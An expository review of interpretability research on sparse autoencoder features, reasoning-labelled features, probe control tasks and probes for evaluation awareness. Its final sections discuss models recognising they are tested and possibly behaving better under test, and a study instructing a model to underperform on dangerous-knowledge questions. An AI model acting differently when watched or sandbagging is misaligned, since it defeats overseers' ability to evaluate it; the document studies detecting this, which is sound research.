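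In one of their examples, a feature's label goes beyond the evidence. An assistant answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the ordinary SAE's active features were only for digits and arithmetic. Showing that the feature detects the error and not just the puzzle would require testing it on the same turn with the correct answer, 88.

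### Would smooth features appear anyway?

A method that rewards smoothness will tend to find smooth features, so finding them is not by itself evidence about the model. Smooth features also don't have to be about meaning. Some of the dense features Sun and colleagues found track only the distance from the start of the text, sentence or paragraph.

How much the objection weakens the evidence depends on how the method works. A Temporal SAE compares neighbouring tokens only during training. Afterwards, it computes its features from one activation at a time, like an ordinary SAE. So if a feature stays active throughout a new passage, the information must be present in each of those activations, and the training reward only affected which information the SAE picked out.

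Bhalla and colleagues also joined unrelated texts and saw some features stay active after the subject changed. The new words were not about the old topic, which suggests that the model itself carried that topic forward. They report this only as an observation on selected examples.

The other methods combine information from several positions themselves, which can turn token detectors into topic detectors. Suppose a direction responds only to the word "cell", which makes up 1% of biology texts and 0.01% of other texts. Its activation at a single token is a poor indicator of topic, because it is inactive on 99% of the tokens even in biology texts. But 500 tokens of a biology text contain the word about five times, and 500 tokens of another text usually don't contain it at all, so the direction's average over 500 tokens distinguishes the two. The model itself never receives such an average over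 a chunk or a turn, but an SAE that encodes it could learn a good biology feature even if the model represented only individual words.

The Persistent SAEs of Luo and colleagues avoid an explicit reward for smoothness. Each feature j has a state that combines its previous value with its new activation a:

state(j, t) = λⱼ · state(j, t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) · a(j, t)

Training sets λⱼ only to improve reconstruction. The state halves after one token when λⱼ = 0.5 and after about 69 tokens when λⱼ = 0.99. Most features ended up with low values, and a small group ended up with high ones. A probe on the features whose state decayed most slowly predicted the subject of joined MMLU questions nearly as well as a probe on features that researchers chose using the subject labels.

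We would not expect this if smoothness came only from the reward. But a slow state is smooth by construction. It is a decaying sum of past detections, much like the weighted word count that Gibson found in GPT-2, so the SAE could be doing the counting instead of the model. However, the tokens that activate slow features are disproportionately punctuation and conjunctions, which doesn't look like a simple count of topic words.

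Luo and colleagues also found that the reward in Temporal SAEs doesn't reliably produce lasting features. When they trained their own, the high-level and low-level groups didn't clearly differ in persistence. In Pythia, the high-level group was less smooth than the low-level one (0.18 against 0.11), the reverse of what Bhalla and colleagues reported.

Whether the model uses the smooth features is a separate matter, and the controls differ widely.

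| Work | Control for the text | Intervention on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | None | Steering with 30 features |
| Lubana and colleagues | Artificial signal with constant statistics, for the activations only | Replacing one node's representation with another's |
| Wang and colleagues | Chunk pairs shuffled across documents; rewritten passages | Steering with 1,000 features |
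| Der and colleagues | Nine random turns beside the right one | Adding feature directions to check estimated effects between features |
| Luo and colleagues | Sentences from different documents | Steering a model's judgement of whether a text contained an attack |
| Sun and colleagues | Examples from other texts | Steering with pairs; ablation of some dense features |

The main experiments all use trained models. A comparison with random weights, like the one that cast doubt on automatic description scores for ordinary SAEs, would be especially useful. Even an untrained attention layer adds a mixture of earlier embeddings to each activation. Topic words would leave a slowly changing trace in that mixture, and a Temporal SAE might detect the trace.

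Steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction. Bhalla and colleagues found that strong steering with a Temporal SAE's feature for medical case reports still produced coherent medical text, while a similar feature from a Matryoshka SAE made the model repeat tokens. We would expect this if the first direction carries a topic and the second a few words. But the model might predict medical text equally well without the first direction.

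Ablation would test this, and Sun and colleagues ablated some dense features. Removing one pair in layer 25 made Gemma's predictions more confident, mostly through the rescaling step before the output. But that pair helps regulate the model's uncertainty and is not one of the pairs that track the subject of a text.

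## Do features labelled as reasoning respond to reasoning or to its vocabulary?

Reasoning models are language models that have learned to write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. These traces have a recognisable vocabulary. "Wait" often comes before a correction, and "Alternatively" may introduce another method. An SAE feature that separates traces from ordinary text could therefore be responding to the reasoning or to these words. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sentences. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the usual word, while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word without any backtracking.

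### Features found around ten words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) argue in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* that some features do correspond to reasoning. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from the traces of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

To find the vocabulary of reasoning, they compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems and ranked words by the difference in frequency. They discarded words that are common in books and picked ten of the rest by hand as signs of uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They then gave each feature a score:

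ReasonScore = s(near) · H^0.7 − s(elsewhere)

Here s(near) is the feature's average activation near the ten words, as a share of the total for all features, and s(elsewhere) is the same share for the rest of the text. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. H is the entropy of the feature's activation over the ten words, scaled so that an even spread gives 1. A feature that is active only around "wait" has an H of 0, so it can't score above 0.

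The researchers took the 200 features with the highest scores, read the texts that activate them and checked which next tokens the features make more likely. They judged that 46 of the 200 features represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

The entropy term excludes features that detect only one word, but a feature equally active on all ten words gets the highest possible entropy (H). The score therefore selects features that are active on the vocabulary of reasoning, whether or not they respond to anything more.

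### What steering changes

Galichin and colleagues then steered the model with these features, adding a feature's direction to the residual stream at twice the feature's maximum activation while the model worked on a problem. They first tried all 46 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four points.

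They also tested the best nine features, along with feature 3942, which shortens the traces, on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The table shows four of the seven features they report. Accuracy is based on the majority answer from four attempts.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average trace on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 tokens |
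| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 tokens |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4,100 tokens |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 tokens |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 tokens |

Six of the seven raised accuracy on all three tests. The abstract reports a 2.2-point gain and 20.5% longer traces together, but they come from different features, 4395 and 16778. Feature 61104 had the largest gain on AIME, four more problems solved out of 30. It shortened the traces on every test, so longer reasoning can't explain its effect. The gains on MATH-500 are partly due to selection, because the researchers chose nine of the features for doing well on that test.

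Other researchers have found similar effects. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, gave two Pythia models the same maths problems with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Copying a few features from runs with the prompt into runs without it raised the probability of the answer in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter one. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) used features to switch a model between reasoning strategies, which corrected enough wrong answers to raise accuracy by seven points. To find these features, it first kept only those that make a strategy's keywords more likely, less than 1% of the total, and then ranked them by how well they control the strategy.

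Steering shows how a direction affects the output, but not what normally activates the feature. A direction that only makes "wait" more likely could still lead the model to check its work, because the model has learned what usually follows that word. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also accepts that features labelled as reasoning can change a model's traces or strategies, while treating the label as open to challenge by other tests.

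Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features of both kinds. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE trained on two models at once, in this case the same reasoning model and its base model. At the token just before each "wait", they estimated how much each feature raises or lowers the probability of that word, and kept the 50 features that raise it most and the 50 that lower it most.

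Amplifying features that promote "wait" often made the model repeat the word endlessly, and reversing them made it disappear. Troitskii and colleagues think these features simply help produce the word. Features that suppress "wait" had more varied effects, such as making the model return to the beginning of the problem or repeatedly express uncertainty. However, all these continuations came from a single problem about prime numbers. On 100 maths problems, four selected features lengthened the median answer by 21% to 45%. Accuracy stayed within three points of the original 81% with three of them and fell to 61% with the fourth.

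### Do the features exist before the model learns to reason?

A feature that only detects words like "wait" should also appear in a model that can't reason, if that model reads text full of those words. To test this, Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model with ordinary text, then continued its training with the reasoning model, with reasoning traces, or with both. They counted one of their 46 features as present if its cosine similarity to some direction in the new SAE was at least 0.7.

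| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

The third row is the best evidence that these features are more than word detectors, because the base model processed the same words and the SAE found almost none of the features. But the method compares directions, and training could have rotated a word detector's direction without changing what activates it, a possibility Galichin and colleagues acknowledge. The method also missed at least 40% of the features even with the right model and text. Comparing the texts that activate the closest match in each SAE would help.

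### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

George Ma, Zhongyuan Liang and colleagues tested the labels themselves in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They started from features that are more active on reasoning traces than on other text. For each text of up to 64 tokens, they recorded a feature's highest activation at any token. They compared 1,000 traces with 1,000 passages from a general text collection using Cohen's d:

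d = (average on traces − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature averages 6 on traces and 2 on other text, with a standard deviation of 5 in both, d is 0.8. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates.

A d of 0.8 is conventionally a large effect, but the two groups still overlap a lot. In one configuration, the researchers also ranked features by how often a randomly chosen reasoning trace activates them more strongly than a randomly chosen text of another kind. The best 100 features averaged only 67%, where chance would give 50%. Most candidates were therefore poor detectors of reasoning even before further tests.

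The comparison also mixes reasoning with topic. One of the two collections of traces consists of hard maths problems, so a feature for mathematics would score well against general text. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using the same problems in both conditions.

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens and short phrases that activate it most strongly on traces, and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary passages. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, spreading them through the text, or adding one three-token phrase. They computed d between the passages with and without the insertion, and classified each feature by its strongest result.

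The main experiments cover seven combinations of model and layer, each with two collections of traces, which makes 14 configurations with 100 candidates each.

| Effect of the best insertion | d | Lowest and highest share of candidates | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66% | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2 | 10–55% | 26% |

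In the paper's headline result, inserting tokens affects 45% to 90% of the candidate features, but this includes small effects. The paper classifies only those with a large effect, 23% to 66%, as fully token-driven. It calls the features in the last row "context-dependent", which here means only that the inserted tokens had little effect on them.

The abstract reports a range of 45% to 90% for 22 configurations, but that range comes from these 14. Including the other eight, which add three models and two other ways of ranking features, widens it to 43% to 96%. In two older models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at most 8% of candidates showed a large effect. How much a feature depends on a few tokens therefore varies considerably with the model or its SAE.

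### How strong is a large effect?

Classifying each feature by the best of eight results should produce few false positives. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so d would rarely reach even the threshold of 0.2 by chance alone.

A bigger problem is that d compares the change with the spread of the activations, not with the feature's activation on real reasoning. Suppose a feature has activation 10 on reasoning and 0 on all ordinary text. After the insertion, it has activation 1 in 30% of the passages and 0 in the rest. The average rises by 0.3 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.32, so d is 0.93. This counts as a large effect, although the activation never exceeds a tenth of its value on reasoning.

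Ma and colleagues report actual activations for layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, on the maths traces. The mean over all candidate features was 417 on ordinary text, 550 on ordinary text with the inserted tokens and 558 on reasoning, so insertion closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so insertion closed only 36% of the gap between medians. A few features with very high activations probably dominate the means. This configuration also had the fewest large effects, so the inserted tokens may come closer to real reasoning in other configurations.

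In the same configuration, putting the tokens at the start, where every later token can attend to them, worked best for about 70% of the features. A feature might be active only on the inserted "First", or it might stay active for the rest of the passage as if a trace had begun. The test can't distinguish these cases because it keeps only the highest activation in each passage, but recording the activation at each position would.

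### Searching for counterexamples

Some features respond to patterns that a few tokens can't reproduce, such as a style of writing. For the candidates with a negligible effect, Ma and colleagues therefore had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, search for counterexamples. Gemini received each feature's top tokens and the traces that activate the feature, and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote five texts that fit the pattern but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the traces that keep the reasoning but avoid the pattern.

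Let M be the feature's highest activation on the original traces. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if its activation was above 0.5 M, and a paraphrase counted as one if its activation was below 0.05 M. The search stopped once it had three of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged from all the evidence whether the feature represents reasoning.

None of the 248 features tested this way passed, and Gemini's verdicts on 236 of them were marked high-confidence. Another 126 features from the additional configurations also failed. If the 248 were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.2% of such features would pass.

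Feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B clearly responds to the vocabulary of reasoning rather than to reasoning itself. It is active on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", whether the sentence continues with a sum about marbles or with wiping a table. It is inactive on a paraphrase of the same sum that begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles". Another feature responds to words like "separately" and "individually", including in instructions for packing china.

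Many of these patterns are typical of the start of a trace, where a model restates the question and outlines a plan. The paper reports truncating the traces to 64 tokens. If the truncation kept the opening of each trace, the selection would have missed most places where a model identifies a mistake or changes its method.

### Did only the wording change?

The counterexamples support the conclusion only if the first kind contains no reasoning and the second preserves it. The published examples don't always meet these conditions.

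One text presented as having no reasoning is about someone hiding from guards who works out how to reach a ventilation shaft and open its grate with a small knife. Another describes how to tell which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for drilled holes. Both contain practical reasoning, so a feature for planning should be active on them. Other examples of text without reasoning are much better. In one, a feature for words like "process" and "topic" was active on a description of an editor marking up a text, which involves no planning.

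Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning. In one original trace, the model plans an answer about the ethics of AI and decides to consider the training data first. The paraphrase states only that ethical risks are greatest when developers collect data. It gives a conclusion without the steps that led to it, so a feature that does respond to reasoning could be inactive on it. The procedure measures the feature's activation on each text, but the paper doesn't describe an independent check of whether the text contains reasoning.

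The search could also reject a fairly good feature. Ten rounds produce 50 texts of each kind, and the search stops once the feature has responded wrongly to three of each. A feature that responds correctly to 90% of the texts would still have about an 89% chance of failing on at least three of 50. In practice, most features failed much sooner. The paper gives the number of rounds for 153 of them, and 75% needed at most two. Those features responded wrongly to at least three texts of each kind, out of ten or fewer, so they were not close to passing.

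It remains unclear whether any feature could meet these criteria, which require it to respond to reasoning in any wording and never to its typical phrases alone. By a similar standard, the French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found would fail as a detector of French text, because it is also active on French names in text in other languages. A control would help, such as applying the same search to features for simpler concepts. If some of those passed and no reasoning feature did, the result would be much stronger evidence about reasoning in particular.

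### Why sparsity could favour a cue

Token features are common in SAEs partly because common tokens are frequent, as Dooms and Wilhelm argue. Ma and colleagues add a second explanation, which depends on how much reasoning varies. They model the activation on a trace as

h = a · v₁ + b · g

The direction v₁ stands for a cue that recurs in many traces, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for everything else about the reasoning. It varies randomly over k − 1 other directions and favours none of them, and b · g has an average squared length of b². The SAE's dictionary W contains exactly the right k directions, all at right angles, so it could reconstruct h perfectly. But it also pays a penalty for its activations z, so it minimises

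‖h − Wz‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

The solution treats each direction separately. It reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue has one large coefficient and loses little. The rest of the reasoning is spread over many coefficients with a typical size of b/√(k − 1), and the penalty removes most of them if k is large. Dividing the threshold λ/2 by this typical size gives

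u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The theorem states that the squared length kept from the varying part is, on average, at most

b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u

The table uses a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2. The fourth column comes from an exact formula in the proof.

| Varying directions (k − 1) | u | Upper bound on the share kept | Exact share kept | Share of the cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 48% | 15% | 81% |
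| 400 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% | 81% |
| 900 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 81% |

The effect can be weaker in SAEs that keep a fixed number K of features instead of applying a penalty. A second theorem limits the share they keep to K/(k − 1) · (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2), which is 38% with K = 20 and 900 directions.

The theorem shows that sparsity favours whatever stays the same from trace to trace. The proof does not require v₁ to stand for a word. If v₁ represented "the writer is revising a plan", the SAE would preserve that just as well. In their model, Ma and colleagues assume that only a surface cue stays the same, but that is the point in dispute. They present the theorem only as motivation for their experiments.

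### A word can be enough without being everything

A feature could represent backtracking and still respond to "Wait, but" in ordinary text, because those words are good evidence that the writer is changing course. The insertion test shows that a few tokens are enough to activate a feature. To find out whether the feature needs them, we have to remove them from real reasoning. Ma and colleagues tried paraphrases only on features that insertion had hardly affected, so they did not run this test on the features with large effects.

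The follow-up by Wang and colleagues varies both the words and the reasoning. They selected one feature from each SAE for each of five kinds of reasoning, such as planning and backtracking. DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote every test passage in two ways, once keeping the reasoning without its usual words and once keeping the words without the reasoning. Unlike in the search by Ma and colleagues, a blind review discarded failed rewrites before anyone measured the features. A Mean-Chunk feature recognised most backtracking passages without their usual words.

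The overall score covers all five kinds of reasoning. It averages how often a feature detects reasoning written without the usual words and how often it correctly rejects passages that have the words but no reasoning. A feature that is never active would score 50%. The ordinary SAE scored 46.6% and the Temporal SAE 25.9%, while three versions of an SAE trained on whole chunks scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. Training on chunks clearly helps, but these SAEs scored only moderately better than a feature that is never active.

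The passages with only the words were harder for the token-level SAEs, because those passages had to include words that had activated these SAEs' features. The scoring method also matters. Wang and colleagues scored each feature of the ordinary SAE by its highest activation at any token, as Ma and colleagues did. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged the backtracking feature's activation over chunks of 128 tokens and adjusted its threshold, the feature rejected 24 percentage points more of the passages with only the words, but detected 31 points fewer of the original backtracking passages.

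### Reasoning spread over many features

Even if no single feature represents reasoning, the model may represent it with many features together. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out this possibility, or features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning.

The candidate features also depended heavily on the choice of traces. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features selected on maths traces were also among the 100 selected on traces about general questions. A feature for reasoning in general should appear in both lists. The small overlap could mean that the method selects features for the style of each collection, or that the model uses different features for different kinds of reasoning.

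Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidates, at the same relative strength Galichin and colleagues used. None of the three improved accuracy. Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal or negative, but one feature lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 37.9% to 13.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These results don't contradict the gains Galichin and colleagues reported, since that study used a different model and selection method and picked the best of 46 features.

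Ma and colleagues applied their tests to the reasoning model and SAE used by Galichin and colleagues. Insertion had a large effect on 46% of the candidate features from maths traces and 25% of those from general questions. But they chose these candidates by Cohen's d rather than ReasonScore, so we don't know how many of Galichin and colleagues' 46 features were among them. Testing those 46 features with reviewed rewrites would check the positive case more directly.

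A probe that combines many features could test whether the model's representation of reasoning is spread across them. Its training texts would have to include each style of writing both with and without reasoning, because otherwise the probe could learn the style instead.

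## Do probes for the model's situation read the situation or the format?

Researchers also train probes to detect the situation a language model is in, but these probes, too, can end up detecting the style of the texts they were trained on. The best-known example is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave better in tests than in ordinary use, so developers would like to detect from its activations when it recognises a test. But test questions usually look different from ordinary requests, and a probe that separates the two may have learned only this difference in appearance.

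### Control tasks

Doubts about probe accuracy are older than this debate. A flexible probe may learn the task by itself from its labelled examples, even if the model never computed the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They took the task of naming each word's part of speech and made a second version in which every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, whatever the sentence. A language model can't have learned such tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The gap between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

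selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes had nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the neural network was much better at memorising words.

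Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent grammar better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to identify the word.

Later work disputes the details. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags are unlike real language, because "love" always has the same random tag but can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how few bits it takes to encode the labels with the probe's help, instead of measuring the probe's accuracy.

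However, a comparison with random labels can't reveal that a probe relies on a cue that correlates with the real labels. Suppose every test question lists options from A to D and no ordinary request does. A probe that detects the list gets 100% with the real labels and about 50% on new prompts with random labels, so its selectivity is high even though it has learned only the format.

A control for this problem has to hold the suspected cue constant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a vector's position in a reasoning trace. Its probes predict whether copying a vector from the trace into another run will lead the model to the right answer. Vectors from early in the trace succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The researchers therefore train the control probes on labels shuffled among vectors at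 the same position.

That work compares probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat the control probes by 0.284 on average, so they detect more than position.

### Evidence that models register a test

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their main probe from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each paired with both a "yes" and a "no" answer. The probe's direction was the average difference between the activations at the two answers. To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto this direction and averaged the projections.

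They tested the probe on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which includes both test prompts and real user requests. At the best of the model's 80 layers, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, far above three simple baselines. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) later tested a much stronger baseline on the same data, a classifier that only counts words.

| Method | AUROC |
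|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.517 |
| Length of the prompt | 0.584 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Probe of Nguyen and colleagues | 0.816 |
| Word counts | 0.993 |

The word counter was trained on this collection's labels and the probe wasn't, so the counter's higher score doesn't make it a better detector. But the two kinds of prompt do differ a lot in wording. Words like "choices" and "would" are typical of the test prompts, while "write" and "me" are typical of the user requests. Any direction that correlates with this difference will score above chance.

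Nguyen and colleagues also applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one set as tests, and between 81% and 100% in the other three. They take this as a sign that such tests look artificial to models. They note that prompts classified as tests often have more structure or formatting, and that the probe misclassified real user requests that resembled maths exercises.

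The probe's direction had little influence on the model's behaviour. When Nguyen and colleagues told the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence telling the model that it was in real use, not in a test, recovered 83%. The model could evidently use this information when the prompt stated it, but perhaps not in the form the probe detects.

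### Exchanging the formats

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested directly whether such probes depend on format. The experiment independently varies a prompt's context and its format. The context is either a test or ordinary use, and the format is either that of a benchmark (a standard test set, often with multiple-choice questions) or that of free conversation.

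This gives four groups of prompts. The test questions in benchmark format come from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The ordinary requests come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. To get ordinary requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite suitable ShareGPT requests as exam questions. The test items in conversational format are the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

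The probe could also have told the prompts apart by length, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT request had 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 groups by length and drew an equal number of requests from each range, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. The rewritten requests are slightly longer than the benchmark questions, and the MuTual lines are shorter, so only the main comparison has matched lengths.

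A standard probe was trained on the two usual groups, benchmark questions and ordinary requests. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. Both used the activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
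|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Test | Conversation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Use | Conversation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | Use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe gets nearly all the rewritten requests wrong, and the result is almost the same in every layer reported, from 8 to 31. A formal tone alone doesn't have this effect. When DeepSeek-V3 made the requests sound academic but left them in free form, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. Some rewrites had accidentally included an answer to the question, which hid part of the effect. Removing these answers raised the error from 55–70% to about 94%.

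The experiment therefore shows that the standard probe responds to the layout of an exam question. Changing the layout is enough to make the probe classify a prompt as a test, just as inserting a few words could activate features labelled as reasoning.

The standard probe's score of 0% on MuTual is much weaker evidence against the probe. Devbunova kept only the opening line of each dialogue and describes this group as an approximation. One line gives a reader hardly any reason to suspect a test, so classifying it as ordinary use is arguably correct.

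### Did the second probe learn the context?

The second probe's perfect score on MuTual is suspicious for the same reason. If the opening lines contain no sign of a test, the probe must be classifying them by something else, such as their length or the style of scripted dialogue.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept. But its training and test prompts come from the same sources, split 80/20. The probe could have learned that questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K and lines from MuTual are tests, and that everything from ShareGPT is ordinary use, even when DeepSeek-V3 has rewritten it. These rules would produce the same results without any general concept of a test. If the split was random, some ShareGPT requests may have been in the training set while their rewritten versions were in the test set.

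Devbunova tested the probes on other sources only once, using 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Both probes classified all of them as ordinary use. The experiment's definition counts these prompts as tests in free form, so both probes were wrong on every one. But the prompts read like requests from a malicious user, so Llama may not represent them as tests either.

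Testing a probe on sources it has never seen would show whether it learned more than how to tell the sources apart. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) shows how much this can matter for probes that detect malicious prompts. Using 29 datasets, they found that a probe's AUROC was 0.998 with an ordinary train-test split. When they held out whole datasets, it fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe.

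Devbunova's design would need several independent sources for each of the four groups, with at least one per group reserved for testing. The ordinary requests could come from WildChat, which is another collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the test questions could come from benchmarks outside the training set. Rewriting benchmark questions as casual requests would also help, because the same source and the same rewriting model would then appear under both labels and in both formats. If the second probe still made few errors, format and source could not explain its success.

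### Format as evidence of a test

Even a perfect version of this experiment would leave a problem of definition, because whether a prompt comes from a benchmark depends on where the researcher found it, and a model can only judge by the text. If a user's request looks exactly like an exam question, a model can reasonably mistake it for a test. Even if a probe accurately detects what the model believes, its answer would then not match the researcher's label. Similarly, GPT-2 may recognise British English through a neuron that counts British spellings.

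Models seem to rely on format cues when asked directly whether a prompt is an evaluation. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had two Phi-3 models classify prompts as evaluation or deployment. They then estimated each token's contribution to the answer with the kind of integral researchers use to find knowledge neurons. In Phi-3-Mini, the top 5% of tokens, mainly multiple-choice markers and formal phrasing, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution. In the larger Phi-3-Medium, the top 5% accounted for about 45%.

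Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the larger model encodes the meaning of the whole prompt. But a weighted count of many ordinary words would spread the contributions in the same way. The comparison covers only two models, and the prompts deliberately include artificial details and test-like formatting.

### Pairs that differ only in the situation

Another way to reduce the influence of format is to build the probe from pairs of prompts that differ only in the situation they describe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses 16 such pairs from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, matched in style, length and topic. One prompt might begin "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The probe's direction is the difference between the model's last-token activations on the two prompts, averaged over the pairs.

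In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, this direction separated benchmark prompts from WildChat requests with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the direction ranked the prompts the wrong way round.

Heidari and colleagues think surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction because the training pairs have the same format. But the pairs still differ in words such as "evaluator", so the direction could represent vocabulary about evaluation. Heidari and colleagues also acknowledge that the test prompts differ in topic, style and length. The direction could still correlate with these differences even though the training pairs are matched, particularly at a layer chosen for its high score.

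They also checked whether the probe's score predicts what a model writes about being tested. Across 1,000 prompts, the rank correlation between the two was at most 0.19 in every model. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was below what random directions achieved. The models rarely mentioned tests, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. Steering with the probe's direction made three of the four models tested mention evaluation more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, but a direction for the vocabulary of evaluation could also do this.

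### A different prompt gives a different direction

If such a direction represents being tested, it should hardly change when the researcher describes the test in different words. Noël wrote six ways to frame a prompt as a test and six ways to frame it as ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text into each. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of framings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

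The directions are still far more alike than unrelated ones would be. About 27% of their variance is common to all 36, 40% depends on how the prompt describes the test, and 32% depends on how it describes ordinary use. The common part might represent the situation, or just vocabulary that the framings share.

This affects comparisons between models. A common score is

score = largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| in any layer

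Noël computed this measure for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and correlated it with the logarithm of model size. The correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on how the test and ordinary use were described. When the description of the test stayed the same, three different descriptions of ordinary use gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Four models are normally too few for a correlation to mean much, but the trend for a given pair of descriptions was similar on separate halves of the test prompts.

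The choice of framing could therefore explain why two studies disagree. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that the score rises with model size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that it falls, using a public set of 203 prompt pairs. Both correlations between score and model size lie within the range Noël obtained by changing the framings.

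Noël also adapted the control task to these directions. For each pair i, let a(i) and b(i) be the activations on the two prompts. The control direction is

d = (1/n) · Σ s(i) · (a(i) − b(i)), with each s(i) chosen at random as +1 or −1

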